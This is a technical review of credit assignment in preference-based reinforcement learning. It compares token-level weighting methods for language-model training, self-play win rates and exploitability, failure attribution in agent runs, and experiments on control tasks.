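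Chen and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and a fixed reward model. GPT-4o mini then compared the model's responses with those of three baselines trained for just as long. One baseline, ABC, spreads the score over the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights. The win percentages below are shares of all comparisons, and ties don't count as wins.

| Opponent | Wins | Losses | Ties |
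|---|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole response | 53% | 36.5% | 10.5% |
| ABC | 52% | 38.0% | 10.4% |
| SCAR | 48% | 43.1% | 8.8% |

With a larger reward model as the judge, the lead over SCAR shrank to about 46% against 44%, while the lead over ordinary training was clearer, at about 51% against 40%.

The evidence for more stable training is weaker. The average jump in PPO's objective over the first 1,000 steps fell from 0.011 to 0.001, but the reported spreads over three runs were 0.034 and 0.013, both larger than that drop. Chen and colleagues also report that token-level methods collapsed at high learning rates, which fits their argument that fine divisions can amplify a reward model's errors.

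### Weights that average one

Multiplying a response's advantage A by token weights wₜ with a mean of 1 keeps the total credit the same, but it changes that response's update from A · Σ gₜ to A · Σ wₜgₜ, where gₜ is the direction that makes token t more likely. Unequal weights generally change the update's direction unless all the gₜ are parallel.

The average effect of these weights depends on what determines them. If a token's weight depends only on the text before it, every option for that token has the same weight. As with the equal split, the weight then changes how fast the policy learns at that point but not which option looks better.

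If the weight also depends on the chosen token or on later text, it can reverse a comparison between tokens. Suppose the weights are 1.8 and 0.2 in episode AC and 1 and 1 in episode AD, so both pairs average 1. After A, C receives 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 and D receives 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, so training favours D although C is better. Subtracting the value of the state before weighting would prevent this, because C would have an advantage of 0.25 and D of −0.25, and positive weights can't change those signs.

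Despite this risk, unequal weights can improve training when they contain relevant information. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, trained models on tasks where programs check several requirements separately. In one task, the model writes database queries, and the programs check their format, whether they run and whether they return the right result. The method replays the finished response twice, with and without the information behind one of the checks, such as an error message. It measures how much the model's next-token predictions change at each position, qₜ, and sets the weight to

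wₜ = (1 − β) + β · qₜ/q̄,

where q̄ is the average change and β = 0.5. The weights average 1 in every response.

A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 71.6% accuracy on six sets of database questions with equal weights and 73.2% with this method. When Zhai and colleagues kept the weights but shuffled their positions within each response, accuracy fell to 71.0%. The gain therefore came from placing credit on the right tokens rather than from simply using unequal weights. A bare preference includes no error message or reference answer to replay. Zhai and colleagues say they have not yet studied rewards judged by a language model.

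Credit assignment may need to account for whether an influence made each token more or less likely, as well as which tokens it affected. In *MEMCALIB*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to give stored notes about a user the right amount of influence. A language model rates how strongly each note influenced the response. The learner then deletes notes from the prompt and measures how much more or less likely each token of the same response becomes. If a note had too much influence, the penalty goes to the tokens it made more likely; if it had too little, the penalty goes to the tokens it made less likely.

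They compared this rule with one that used only the size of the change. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the notes' actual influence matches the intended influence.

| Credit assigned to | Size of the change only | Size and direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Tokens | 74.7 | 79.5 |

A similar method with equal token weights scored 72.3. Sentence-level credit did better with the cruder signal, as Chen and colleagues would predict, but token-level credit did better with the directional signal. The right level of detail therefore seems to depend on the quality of the signal as well as on how people judge language. These scores are averages over three runs with one model, and the gap between sentence-level and token-level credit with the directional signal is small.

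### When the weights contain no information

Methods that compute weights from the model's own probabilities have a further problem, because dividing by the total turns any scores into weights, even when the scores are meaningless. If three tokens each score 0.000001 and a fourth scores 0.000009, normalising directly gives the fourth token 75% of the credit. Adding 0.001 to every score first gives each token almost exactly 25%. When the differences between the scores are just noise, the division of credit therefore depends on an implementation detail.

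LoRA is a common technique that freezes a language model and trains small additional matrices. Lafuente-Mercado (2026) argues that a model trained this way stays so close to the original that the difference between their token probabilities is likely to be too small to indicate which tokens matter. ARCA, his alternative, weights each token by how much the added matrices change the model's internal state at that position.

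He trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with exact-match rewards and tested it on 200 held-out problems. Effective tokens are the share of a response's tokens that would carry the credit if it were divided evenly among them.

| Weights based on | Effective tokens | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit | 100% | 62.0% | 67.5% |
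| Improbable tokens | 5% | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| Drops in uncertainty | 7% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Difference from the original model | 6% | 56.5% | 67.0% |
| ARCA | 33% | 59.0% | 68.0% |

Equal credit did best on one attempt. Most differences are within the noise, since the standard error of each percentage is about 3 points and each method had only one run. Lafuente-Mercado treats the low figures for effective tokens as a sign of degenerate weights, but he did not train a model without LoRA for comparison. Most tokens are easy for a language model to predict, so weights based on improbable tokens would probably be concentrated anyway.

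A method's fallback when it finds no signal also matters. Cao and colleagues go back to equal credit, which happened more often as training progressed and the responses in each group began to receive identical rewards. S2T-RLHF sets a sentence's influence vector to zero if it can't make a valid variant. If other sentences have measurable influence, that sentence gets almost no share, so its tokens keep only the factor 1 − λ. A failed measurement therefore has the same effect as evidence that the sentence didn't matter. Equal credit is the safer default because it leaves the original update unchanged.

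### Which methods have faced self-play preferences

The unequal methods above were all developed with a reward that scores each response separately.

| Method | Division among tokens | Training signal in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Equal | Win rates against the current policy |
| Direct Nash Optimization | Equal | Pairs chosen by GPT-4's scores, renewed each round |
| RTO | Log ratios from a DPO model | Rewards learned from fixed preference data |
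| RED | Changes in score as the text grows | Fixed reward model |
| SCAR | Shapley values | Fixed reward model |
| S2T-RLHF | Sentences, then tokens | Fixed reward model |
| Zhai and colleagues | Changes in replayed predictions | Automatic checks |
| ARCA | Changes in the model's internal state | Exact-match answers |
| Cao and colleagues | Changes after deleting notes | A judge's ratings of single responses |

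Some of these methods would be easier than others to combine with self-play. Log ratios need little extra computation, because each round of SPPO produces a new model whose token probabilities can be compared with the old one's. The rewards would need recalculating each round, since the opponents change. RED needs scores for unfinished responses, but a judge can't sensibly compare half a response with a complete one. A critic that predicts the final win rate could supply the scores, which would turn RED into the kind of value estimation that Lang and colleagues use for whole turns.

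Deleting words or sentences takes the most compute of the options. With ten sentences and three variants of each, S2T-RLHF scores 30 extra texts per response. In a group of eight, comparing each variant with the other seven responses would take 1,680 judgements, on top of the 28 for the original group. Most of these would add no useful information if the judge only outputs a winner, since deleting one word rarely changes the result. The preference model would have to output probabilities accurate enough for a change of one or two percentage points to be meaningful.

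## What can a self-play win rate say about how good a policy is?

In pure self-play, the average of the learner's per-episode win rates stays at zero throughout training however good the policy becomes, so it can't be used to measure progress.

### Why the average is always zero

A policy's expected preference against itself, P(π, π), is the average of P(x, y) when x and y are independent episodes from π. The pairs (x, y) and (y, x) are equally likely, and P(x, y) = −P(y, x), so the average is zero whether the policy is untrained or perfect. The win rate ranks the episodes of one policy, which is enough for training, but it doesn't compare the policy with a fixed reference.

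When the opponents come from a queue of recent episodes, the average win rate can rise above zero. Suppose the queue in the two-step task still holds episodes from the uniform policy, while the current policy chooses A 90% of the time. The average win rate is 0.4. It falls back to zero once the queue fills with newer episodes, even though the policy has not got worse. The win rate measures how much better the policy does than its recent versions, so a decline may mean that training has converged.

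### Fixed opponents and past policies

A fixed opponent provides the missing reference point. In the two-step task, a policy's average win rate against the uniform policy rises from 0 at the start to 0.4 when it plays A with probability 0.9, and to 0.75 when it always plays A and then C.

But the win rate against a weak opponent soon stops distinguishing good policies from better ones. In the earlier task with 100 equally important decisions, policies that make the good choice 70% and 80% of the time both have win rates above 0.99 against the uniform policy. Yet the 80% policy has a win rate of about 0.9 against the 70% policy.

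When preferences are cyclic, comparing policies against a fixed opponent can also rank the wrong one higher. Against the earlier player who picks rock 40% of the time, always playing paper scores 0.1 and the even mixture scores 0, but always playing paper loses every game to an opponent who always plays scissors.

Comparing each policy with its predecessor is no more reliable. In the table, exploitability is the largest margin any opponent can achieve against the policy.

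| Policy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Margin over predecessor | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% | – | 0.4 |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| 4 (same as 1) | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Average of 1, 2 and 3 | 33% | 33% | 33% | – | 0 |

Each policy beats the one before it in 58% of games, counting ties as half a win, yet after three updates the learner is back at the policy it started with. More comparisons would not help, because the margins are real differences between the policies rather than sampling noise.

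Playing against a pool of past policies does reveal the cycle. Policy 4 ties with policy 1, loses to policy 2 by 0.16 and beats policy 3 by 0.16, so its average against the pool is zero. The even mixture also averages zero, but we can distinguish them by their worst result against the pool, which is −0.16 for policy 4 and 0 for the even mixture.

### Exploitability

The exploitability of π is the maximum of P(q, π) over all policies q. It is never negative, since q could be a copy of π, and it is zero only for a minimax winner. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the duality gap, which adds up what a challenger could gain on each side of the game. The paper's preference scale is half as wide as the one used here, so its duality gap equals the exploitability defined above.

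Exploitability is easy to compute when there are only a few options. Trying each option against the policy is enough, because a mixture of options can't do better than its best component. Swamy and colleagues could compare their policy with the exact minimax winner in the task with three options, but not in the four-legged robot task.

For larger tasks, one can freeze the policy and train an opponent against it, using the opponent's win rate as an ordinary reward that doesn't change during training. This takes another training run for each policy tested, and the opponent faces the same credit-assignment problem. If training doesn't find the best opponent, its winning margin is only a lower bound on exploitability. The policy's worst result against a pool of opponents also gives a lower bound and takes less compute, but the bound can be loose. For policy 4 it is 0.16, while the true exploitability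 is 0.4. When a preference model decides the winner, a trained opponent may win by exploiting the model's errors.

A penalty for moving away from the reference policy changes which policy has a gap of zero. In the earlier example with τ = 0.25, the equilibrium policy of the penalised game gives the better response 88% of the time. Its penalised gap is zero, but an opponent who always gives the better response still beats it by 0.12.

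Theorems often bound the distance to the equilibrium instead of the gap. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) converts a bound on the distance into a bound on the gap for the penalised game, but the result includes the factor 2|Y|²/β, where |Y| is the number of possible responses and β is the strength of the penalty. With ten responses and β = 0.1, a KL divergence of 0.001 gives a bound of at least 2, although preferences alone can't produce a gap above 1 on that scale. A language model has far more possible responses, so such a bound has no practical use there.

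### Which policy the guarantee covers

The self-play theorem bounds the exploitability of the average of all policies from training. In the table, that average has zero exploitability, although each policy in it is exploitable. The final policy can get steadily worse while the average improves.

Hedge does this in rock-paper-scissors. Each update multiplies an option's probability by exp(η · win rate), then divides all three by a constant Z so they add up to 1. The three win rates sum to zero, so the update changes the product of the probabilities only through the division by Z³. Z is the policy's average of exp(η · win rate). Since the policy's average win rate is zero and the exponential curves upward, Z is greater than 1 unless all three win rates are zero. The product therefore shrinks with every update, which moves the policy away from the even mixture, where the product is largest.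 With η = 0.4, the distance from the even mixture doubles about every 27 updates when the policy is close to it.

Averaging the action probabilities at each step isn't the same as picking a stored policy at random before each episode. If one policy in the two-step task always plays AC and another always plays BD, the step-by-step average also produces AD and BC. A single policy can reproduce the random pick, but only if its second action can depend on its first. In Nash-EMA, Munos and colleagues average the network's parameters instead, which gives an opponent that roughly approximates a mixture of past policies.

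Swamy and colleagues' practical algorithm keeps the policy that does best on validation data. When preferences are cyclic, the choice depends on which opponents are used for validation. A policy's win rate against itself can't guide the choice, because it is always one half. The selected policy's score also needs checking on fresh comparisons. If 20 equally good policies are each scored on 100 comparisons, the one with the highest score will look about 0.19 better than it is, on average, on a scale from −1 (always loses) to 1 (always wins).

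Last-iterate results avoid the problem by guaranteeing that the final policy approaches equilibrium. Chen and colleagues compare how many updates several algorithms need to reach a gap of δ, ignoring logarithmic factors except in the last row.

| Algorithm | Updates grow with | Guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Online mirror descent | 1/δ² | Average policy |
| SPPO | 1/δ² | Average policy |
| ONPO | 1/δ | Average policy |
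| Magnetic Preference Optimization | 1/δ² | Final policy |
| EGPO | 1/δ | Final policy |
| OMWU | log(1/δ) | Final policy |

Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Update (OMWU) is a small change to Hedge. The learner takes a trial step using the previous round's win rates and measures win rates against the resulting policy. It then returns to its starting point and takes the real step using the new win rates, so the update reacts to where the policy is heading. In the example where Hedge doubles the distance every 27 updates, OMWU halves it about every 24.

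Chen and colleagues' theorem assumes an equilibrium that gives every option a positive probability. Rock-paper-scissors has one, but the two-step task does not, because its only minimax winner always plays AC. Tasks in which some responses are simply bad also lack such an equilibrium. Even when the assumption holds, the policy may oscillate during a long initial phase. The worst-case length of this phase includes the factor 1/ε⁶, where ε is the equilibrium's smallest probability. With 100 options, ε is at most 1/100, so the factor is at least 10¹², though Chen and colleagues believe their bounds are loose.

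In experiments on random preference matrices with 10 or 100 options, OMWU usually came closest to equilibrium. Methods with a penalty levelled off at a gap from equilibrium set by the penalty's strength. SPPO, Magnetic Preference Optimization and ONPO failed to converge, possibly because the researchers allowed only ten gradient steps for the inner problem in each round. The researchers lacked the resources to test a language model. Swamy and colleagues also name last-iterate convergence as an open problem when the learner observes only sampled comparisons.

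### Finding the step that lost the comparison

A low win rate or high exploitability doesn't show where in an episode the policy went wrong. To find out, one can replace a single action, run rollouts from that point as described earlier, and measure the change in win rate.

The table applies this to episode BC with a uniform policy and uniform opponents. The replacement action comes from the policy, so the win rate before each action is the average result of redrawing that action.

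| Step | Action | Expected win rate before | Expected win rate after | Change | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| 2 | C | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.125 |

B was the mistake, while C was the right choice in a losing episode. Both methods divide the same total of −0.25, but an equal split assigns the same blame to every step, so a plot of its per-step rewards for a lost episode is always a flat line.

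The measurement needs the right baseline, because redrawing one action also redraws everything after it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) addresses this problem in a tool for debugging language-model agents. Suppose only the second of three decisions matters and the policy gets it wrong half the time. In a failed run, half of the continuations succeed after redrawing either the first or second decision, but none succeed after redrawing the third. Shah's rule selects the latest step whose redraw changes the outcome by more than sampling error, which here is the second. The expected success rate is 50% before each of the first two decisions and 0% before the third, so subtracting neighbouring values, as in the table, finds the same step and also measures its effect, a drop of 50 percentage points.

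Redrawing an action from the policy can miss a mistake that the policy makes habitually. If the policy chooses B 95% of the time, drawing again raises the win rate by only 0.05, although A is worth 1.0 more than B. If it always chooses B, nothing changes. Finding such habits requires forcing an alternative action, such as the one a stronger policy would take. The performance difference lemma then splits the whole margin between the two policies by timestep.

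If a run fails only when two steps both go wrong, correcting either one prevents the failure, so their separate effects add up to twice the total effect. Shah uses Shapley values to divide the blame between steps. In a simulated case of this kind, the two responsible steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step received about 0. He validated the method only on simulated runs with known causes.

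### What counts as decisive

Researchers also disagree about what makes a step decisive. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step as the earliest mistake that, if corrected and followed by suitably adjusted actions, would turn failure into success. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) defines it as the action after which failure is inevitable. If an agent makes a recoverable error at step 3 and an irreparable one at step 9, the decisive step can be step 3 under the first definition and step 9 under the second.

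*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) holds a step responsible for a failure if any of three proposed replacements leads to success. When continuations are random, this rule can blame a step that made no difference. If an ordinary retry succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of three retries succeeds 49% of the time. The method repaired 42.7% of 1,299 failed runs, but in nearly two thirds of those repairs a model predicted the new outcome and the repaired run was not executed.

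### The cost of an answer

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and the policy completes the episode n times from the state before each action. Each completed episode gets one comparison against a fresh opponent. If the odds are near even, the win rate for each state has a standard error of 1/√n, and the difference between neighbouring states' win rates has a standard error of √(2/n).

| Continuations per state | Comparisons | Simulation cost in full episodes | Standard error of each step's effect |
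|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 800 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 0.05 |

In the task with 100 equally important decisions, an early mistake would be barely detectable even in the last row, because one bad choice lowers the win rate by only about 0.06. With 100 steps to test, about five would also exceed two standard errors by chance. The method works best when one or two steps have large effects. If the win rate drops sharply at a single point, repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range finds it in about seven tests, or 5,600 comparisons at 800 per test.

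Using the same random events for both versions of an episode cancels some of the noise. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, did this in a simulator where eight agents fight a fire. Even 256 replays of each possible action were too few to rank one agent's 20 actions, because chance affected the fire far more than a single action did. The replays still showed that four trained critics predicted the team's return well, with an R² of about 0.9, but assigned effects to single actions that were 9 to 42 times too large. Shah notes that sharing random events is hard for language models, whose contexts diverge after a changed action.

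Another way to reduce the number of replays is to test only promising steps. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays at most four steps of each programming run, favouring steps where the model is uncertain and steps that change files. Training still took 321 GPU-hours, compared with 188 without replays. The method skips steps where the model is nearly certain, so it would miss the habitual mistakes described above.

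### Asking a model to read the log

Having a language model read the record of a failed run takes far less compute than replaying the run. In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 tests, the best method identified the decisive step in 14.2% of runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. These found the step in 43–52% of short runs (9 steps on average) and 25–39% of longer ones (29 steps on average). The percentages for long runs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests a sample of only 28, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

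The correct answers in this benchmark are the judgements of three experts, who spent a total of 84 hours labelling 184 failures and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error by what would happen if it were corrected, but the experts worked from the logs and did not rerun the episodes.

A language model can still help narrow down which steps to replay. In *InT* (2026), a model checks its own failed reasoning, finds the first mistake and proposes a corrected step. This avoids sampling many continuations from every step. After a lost comparison, we could then sample a few hundred continuations from before and after the suspected step to test whether the win rate fell there.

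## Which method learns best in experiments?

No method has performed best on every task. Two studies have compared self-play, which splits credit equally, with alternatives on control tasks, but both changed other things along with the source of credit. In the first, self-play matched or beat a reward model except on some tasks with noisy labels. In the second, it had the highest average score on one task and the lowest on two others.

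### Self-play against a reward model

Swamy and colleagues trained simulated robots with SAC using two reward methods, keeping the policy and critic networks the same size in both. One method gave every timestep an equal share of the episode's win rate. The other used a model that scored single states and actions, which they fitted to comparisons of whole episodes and refitted after every 256 policy updates. A program did all the judging, and the main comparisons cover 10 runs with different random seeds.

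| Preferences | How the judge decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Higher total reward wins | Self-play matched or beat the reward model |
| Noisy | The same, with some labels flipped at random | About equal on some tasks, self-play clearly worse on others |
| History-dependent | Higher total wins, but reward in the last quarter must stay below a limit | Self-play consistently learned to hold back at the end, the reward model often did not |
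| Cyclic | Three groups of judges with conflicting preferences | Self-play came very close to the minimax winner, the reward model settled on one option |

In the history-dependent task, a policy that earns reward at a steady rate can collect at most four times the limit on reward in the last quarter of the episode. A policy with a higher total must have earned reward faster early on and then slowed down.

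The cyclic test used PPO and a single choice among three options. Suppose 50% of the judges care only that b beats c, 30% only that c beats a, and 20% only that a beats b. The minimax winner then picks a 50% of the time, b 30% and c 20%, so each option's share equals the share of judges with no opinion about it. Swamy and colleagues trained for 50 million steps and averaged the choices over all of training, which is the average that the theorem covers. They gave the reward-model version a randomness bonus 100 times as large as self-play's, because a smaller one made it settle too early on an arbitrary option. Refitting the reward model less often had the same effect, and refitting it more often made training unstable. A lack of tuning therefore does not fully explain why this version failed to find a mixture.

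According to the abstract, self-play learns "significantly more efficiently" than reward models. With accurate labels, this holds for only some of the tasks. The learning curves also measure efficiency in simulated timesteps, not in judgements. Self-play used a million judgements, or 100 for each of 10,000 episodes. The reward model used 2.5 million, or about 250 per episode if training lasted equally long.

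Besides freezing the reward model, Swamy and colleagues tried training it on comparisons of short clips, as is usual in this field. This helped on some tasks and hurt on others. They left out techniques that can make reward models more efficient, such as averaging over several models and choosing the most informative pairs to label. They argue that these would help a learned preference model just as much.

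In the tests with accurate and noisy labels, the two methods differed in both the source of the reward and the size of the replay buffer, although the paper describes the source of the reward as the only difference. Self-play's smaller buffer could affect learning speed by itself. In the history-dependent test, a reward model with access to the history might have done better.

The experiment therefore compares two sources of reward. It doesn't show whether the equal split is a good way to divide a win rate, because every self-play run on the robots used that split.

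### Four methods on the same tasks

Yu's draft, which has not been peer reviewed, compares self-play with methods that assign credit more finely. All the methods used the same policy network and PPO's limit on the size of each update. Yu wrote down the statistical tests and predictions before the main runs.

The first two methods are the per-step comparisons described earlier, the first without a critic and the second with one. The third fits a reward model to the same comparisons and trains the policy with PPO on the model's rewards. The fourth is self-play with whole-episode comparisons. The table gives the average final return over 10 runs with 95% confidence intervals, and higher is better on every task.

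| Task | Per-step comparisons | With critic | Reward model and PPO | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,481 ± 162 | 2,196 ± 523 | 2,371 ± 690 | 1,310 ± 363 |
| Hopper | 1,881 ± 414 | 2,114 ± 171 | 1,827 ± 162 | 2,564 ± 688 |
| LunarLander | 262 ± 4 | 258 ± 12 | 205 ± 11 | 102 ± 47 |
| Acrobot | −128 ± 94 | −86 ± 3 | −208 ± 110 | −126 ± 94 |

A different method has the highest average on each task, but most leads are uncertain. On Hopper, self-play's interval overlaps those of all three other methods. On HalfCheetah, the critic and the reward model score about the same, and both score well above self-play. The ranking is clearest on LunarLander, where both per-step methods beat the reward model and self-play is far behind.

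On Acrobot, a single failed run explains the gap between the first two methods. An episode that never succeeds scores −500, so nine runs at about −87 and one at −500 would average −128, with an interval of about ±94. Yu reports one such failure for per-step comparisons and none with the critic. Self-play's figures are nearly identical, so it probably also had one failed run.

In a fifth task, MiniGrid DoorKey, the learner must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it earns reward only at the goal. Self-play and both per-step methods reached 100% success by the end of training, but self-play took longer. Its average return over training was 0.65, compared with 0.83 for each per-step method and 0.81 for the reward model. Yu had expected self-play to be competitive on this task and had not expected it to do so well on Hopper, so any explanation of these two results was formed after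 the results were known.

### Was self-play at a disadvantage?

Yu's version of self-play scores each episode against the last 64 and splits the win rate equally over the episode's timesteps. PPO, with its usual critic, then updates the policy. Swamy and colleagues used SAC for continuous control, so the results on HalfCheetah and Hopper don't show how well their original method would have done. They used PPO for discrete actions, so the change of optimiser is less of a concern on LunarLander, Acrobot and MiniGrid.

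The difference in the number of labels is much larger. Self-play compares each of the 3,000 episodes on HalfCheetah with 64 others, which takes 192,000 labels. Comparing all pairs in each group at every timestep takes 10.5 million, about 55 times as many. The reward model also learned from these per-step labels, so its lead over self-play on HalfCheetah doesn't show which method does better when both learn from whole-episode comparisons, as they did in Swamy and colleagues' study.

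Yu's runs with smaller label budgets allow a fairer comparison. On HalfCheetah, with the smallest budget of about 150,000 labels, per-step comparisons scored about 1,230 without a critic and 1,410 with one. Self-play scored 1,310 with slightly more labels, so the advantage of per-step comparisons largely disappears on this task when the budgets are similar.

The number of labels can't explain why self-play scored lower than the per-step methods on LunarLander. Both per-step methods scored almost 260 with the smallest budget, about 100,000 labels. Self-play scored 102 with at least 128,000 labels, and it used more if the episodes were shorter than the 1,000-step limit. The kind of label might explain the gap, because a comparison that starts halfway through a descent provides information that a comparison of complete episodes does not.

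Two other features of the self-play version may also have hurt it on LunarLander. The first is that its queue mixes episodes with different starts, so an easy start can raise an episode's win rate whatever the policy does. The per-step methods compare landers that start with the same position, initial push and terrain. The second is the division by each episode's own length. With discounting, this makes the total penalty for a loss smaller in longer episodes, as calculated earlier, so a losing lander gains by hovering until time runs out. On Hopper, the same bias would encourage a losing robot to stay upright for longer, which is usually an improvement. The length bias therefore fits self-play's results on both tasks, but Yu didn't test it.

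An early mistake in the draft gives slight evidence for the equal split. Yu's first version of self-play gave the whole score at the last timestep, and it failed on CartPole, an easy pole-balancing task. PPO's settings multiply the direct effect of a later reward by about 0.94 for each step of delay, which leaves 0.2% after 100 steps. The critic has to supply the rest of the signal. The main self-play runs used an equal split, but the correction may also have introduced the queue, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the split.

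### Why the ranking depends on the task

A smaller experiment in Yu's appendix isolates the effect of assigning credit by whole episode or by action. None of the versions in the table below has a critic. The whole-episode versions give every action in an episode the same credit, based on the complete episode, while the others base each action's credit on what followed it. "True returns" means the learner saw the actual rewards, scaled within each group as in GRPO. The figures are averages over five runs.

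| Task | True returns, whole episode | True returns, per step | Comparisons, whole episode | Comparisons, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 1 | 499 ± 2 | 500 ± 0 | 499 ± 2 |
| Acrobot | −90 ± 3 | −86 ± 2 | −87 ± 2 | −86 ± 1 |
| LunarLander | 228 ± 67 | 242 ± 33 | 151 ± 149 | 262 ± 7 |
| Hopper | 1,393 ± 343 | 1,287 ± 274 | 1,627 ± 552 | 1,594 ± 451 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 ± 141 | 1,123 ± 170 | −39 ± 64 | 1,094 ± 179 |

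Per-step credit makes a very large difference on HalfCheetah and almost none on Hopper, whether the signal is a comparison or an exact return. When every action in a 1,000-step HalfCheetah episode received the same credit, the exact return was as useless as a comparison, so the problem there isn't that comparisons leave out the size of the rewards.

Episode length probably explains much of this. HalfCheetah always runs for the full 1,000 steps, so each action's credit contains noise from 999 others. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, which happens quickly before it is trained. Early in training, fewer actions therefore share each result, and the same number of timesteps yields more episodes. By the time episodes become long, the policy has learned to stay upright. Shorter episodes also reduce the difference in the number of labels used by self-play and per-step comparisons. Per-step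 comparisons use up to 3.5 labels per timestep, or up to about 350 for a 100-step episode, while self-play always uses 64 per episode.

Self-play scored 1,310 on HalfCheetah in the main experiment, while whole-episode comparisons scored −39 in this one. The equal split and PPO's critic may have made whole-episode preferences work on this task. But the self-play runs also lasted 3 million timesteps instead of 2 million and compared each episode with 64 opponents instead of seven, and nobody has yet separated these effects.

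The control experiments by Assmus and colleagues provide independent evidence on how episode length affects learning, although they didn't test self-play. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, all three whole-episode methods did worse as episodes got longer. On HalfCheetah, two did worse and P3O stayed about the same. On Ant, a four-legged robot, one did worse, P3O again stayed about the same, and a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training improved. The researchers excluded tasks where episodes often end early, so their results can't confirm the explanation for Hopper.

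On the two walking tasks, where the reward model explained nearly all the comparisons, policies trained with it did about as well as those trained with the comparison critic. They did worse on Acrobot and LunarLander, where the model's accuracy was 80% and 70%. Yu attributes the worse results to per-step rewards that explain the comparisons badly.

But the simulator created every label by adding up per-step rewards, so rewards that explain all the labels exist in all four tasks. On Acrobot, the simulator subtracts a point per step until the arm succeeds, so a model that gave every timestep the same negative reward would correctly rank any two episodes of different lengths. The low accuracy therefore shows that the model failed to find suitable rewards that exist. On LunarLander, one difficulty may be that the model has to predict, from the last observation and action, the 100 points that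 the simulator adds for a landing or subtracts for a crash. A larger network, longer training or extra inputs might change the ranking on both tasks.

### How much is lost without the true reward

Yu also trained policies with ordinary PPO on the simulator's reward. On LunarLander, per-step comparisons scored 262 and PPO scored 235, a statistically significant difference, even though the comparisons gave less information than the reward. The two methods were about equal on Hopper after 5 million timesteps, at 2,057 and 1,978, though with intervals of nearly ±400. On HalfCheetah, PPO scored 4,488, about three times as much as per-step comparisons and nearly twice the 2,371 that PPO reached with the learned reward, even though that reward explained 99% of the comparisons.

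Most of the shortfall from PPO on HalfCheetah remains when true returns are used instead of comparisons. GRPO with per-step credit and the true returns scored only 1,622, close to the 1,481 for comparisons. Neither GRPO nor plain per-step comparisons uses a critic, which suggests that PPO's critic accounts for much of its lead over both. Across the four main tasks, Yu found no significant difference between GRPO and per-step comparisons, but the data could rule out a difference of more than 10% only on LunarLander.

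PPO may have scored lower than per-step comparisons on LunarLander partly because of its settings. Yu tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes over each batch of data. With the settings used in the main experiment, the average return over training was 114 for PPO and 155 for per-step comparisons. With the best settings for each method, the averages were 149 and 155. This test did not include self-play, which also used PPO with a critic, so better settings might have raised its LunarLander score as well. On Acrobot, PPO was the least sensitive to these settings and per-step comparisons were the most sensitive.

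Taking the advantage from a learned model of action values alone, which led to the decline on HalfCheetah, also did poorly on Hopper, where it scored 522 against 1,881 for comparisons with no critic. Yu then corrected the learned values with the observed comparisons. This prevented the decline and scored 2,189 on Hopper and 1,766 on HalfCheetah, no better than the simpler critic that estimates only the value of states.

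The reward model is also a learned substitute for the judge, yet it worked well on these two tasks, probably because PPO adds up the model's rewards over the states that followed an action. If an overrated action leads to a fall, the episode ends and the rewards stop. A model that supplies the advantage directly has no such check, so the policy can keep choosing an overrated action until new comparisons correct the model.
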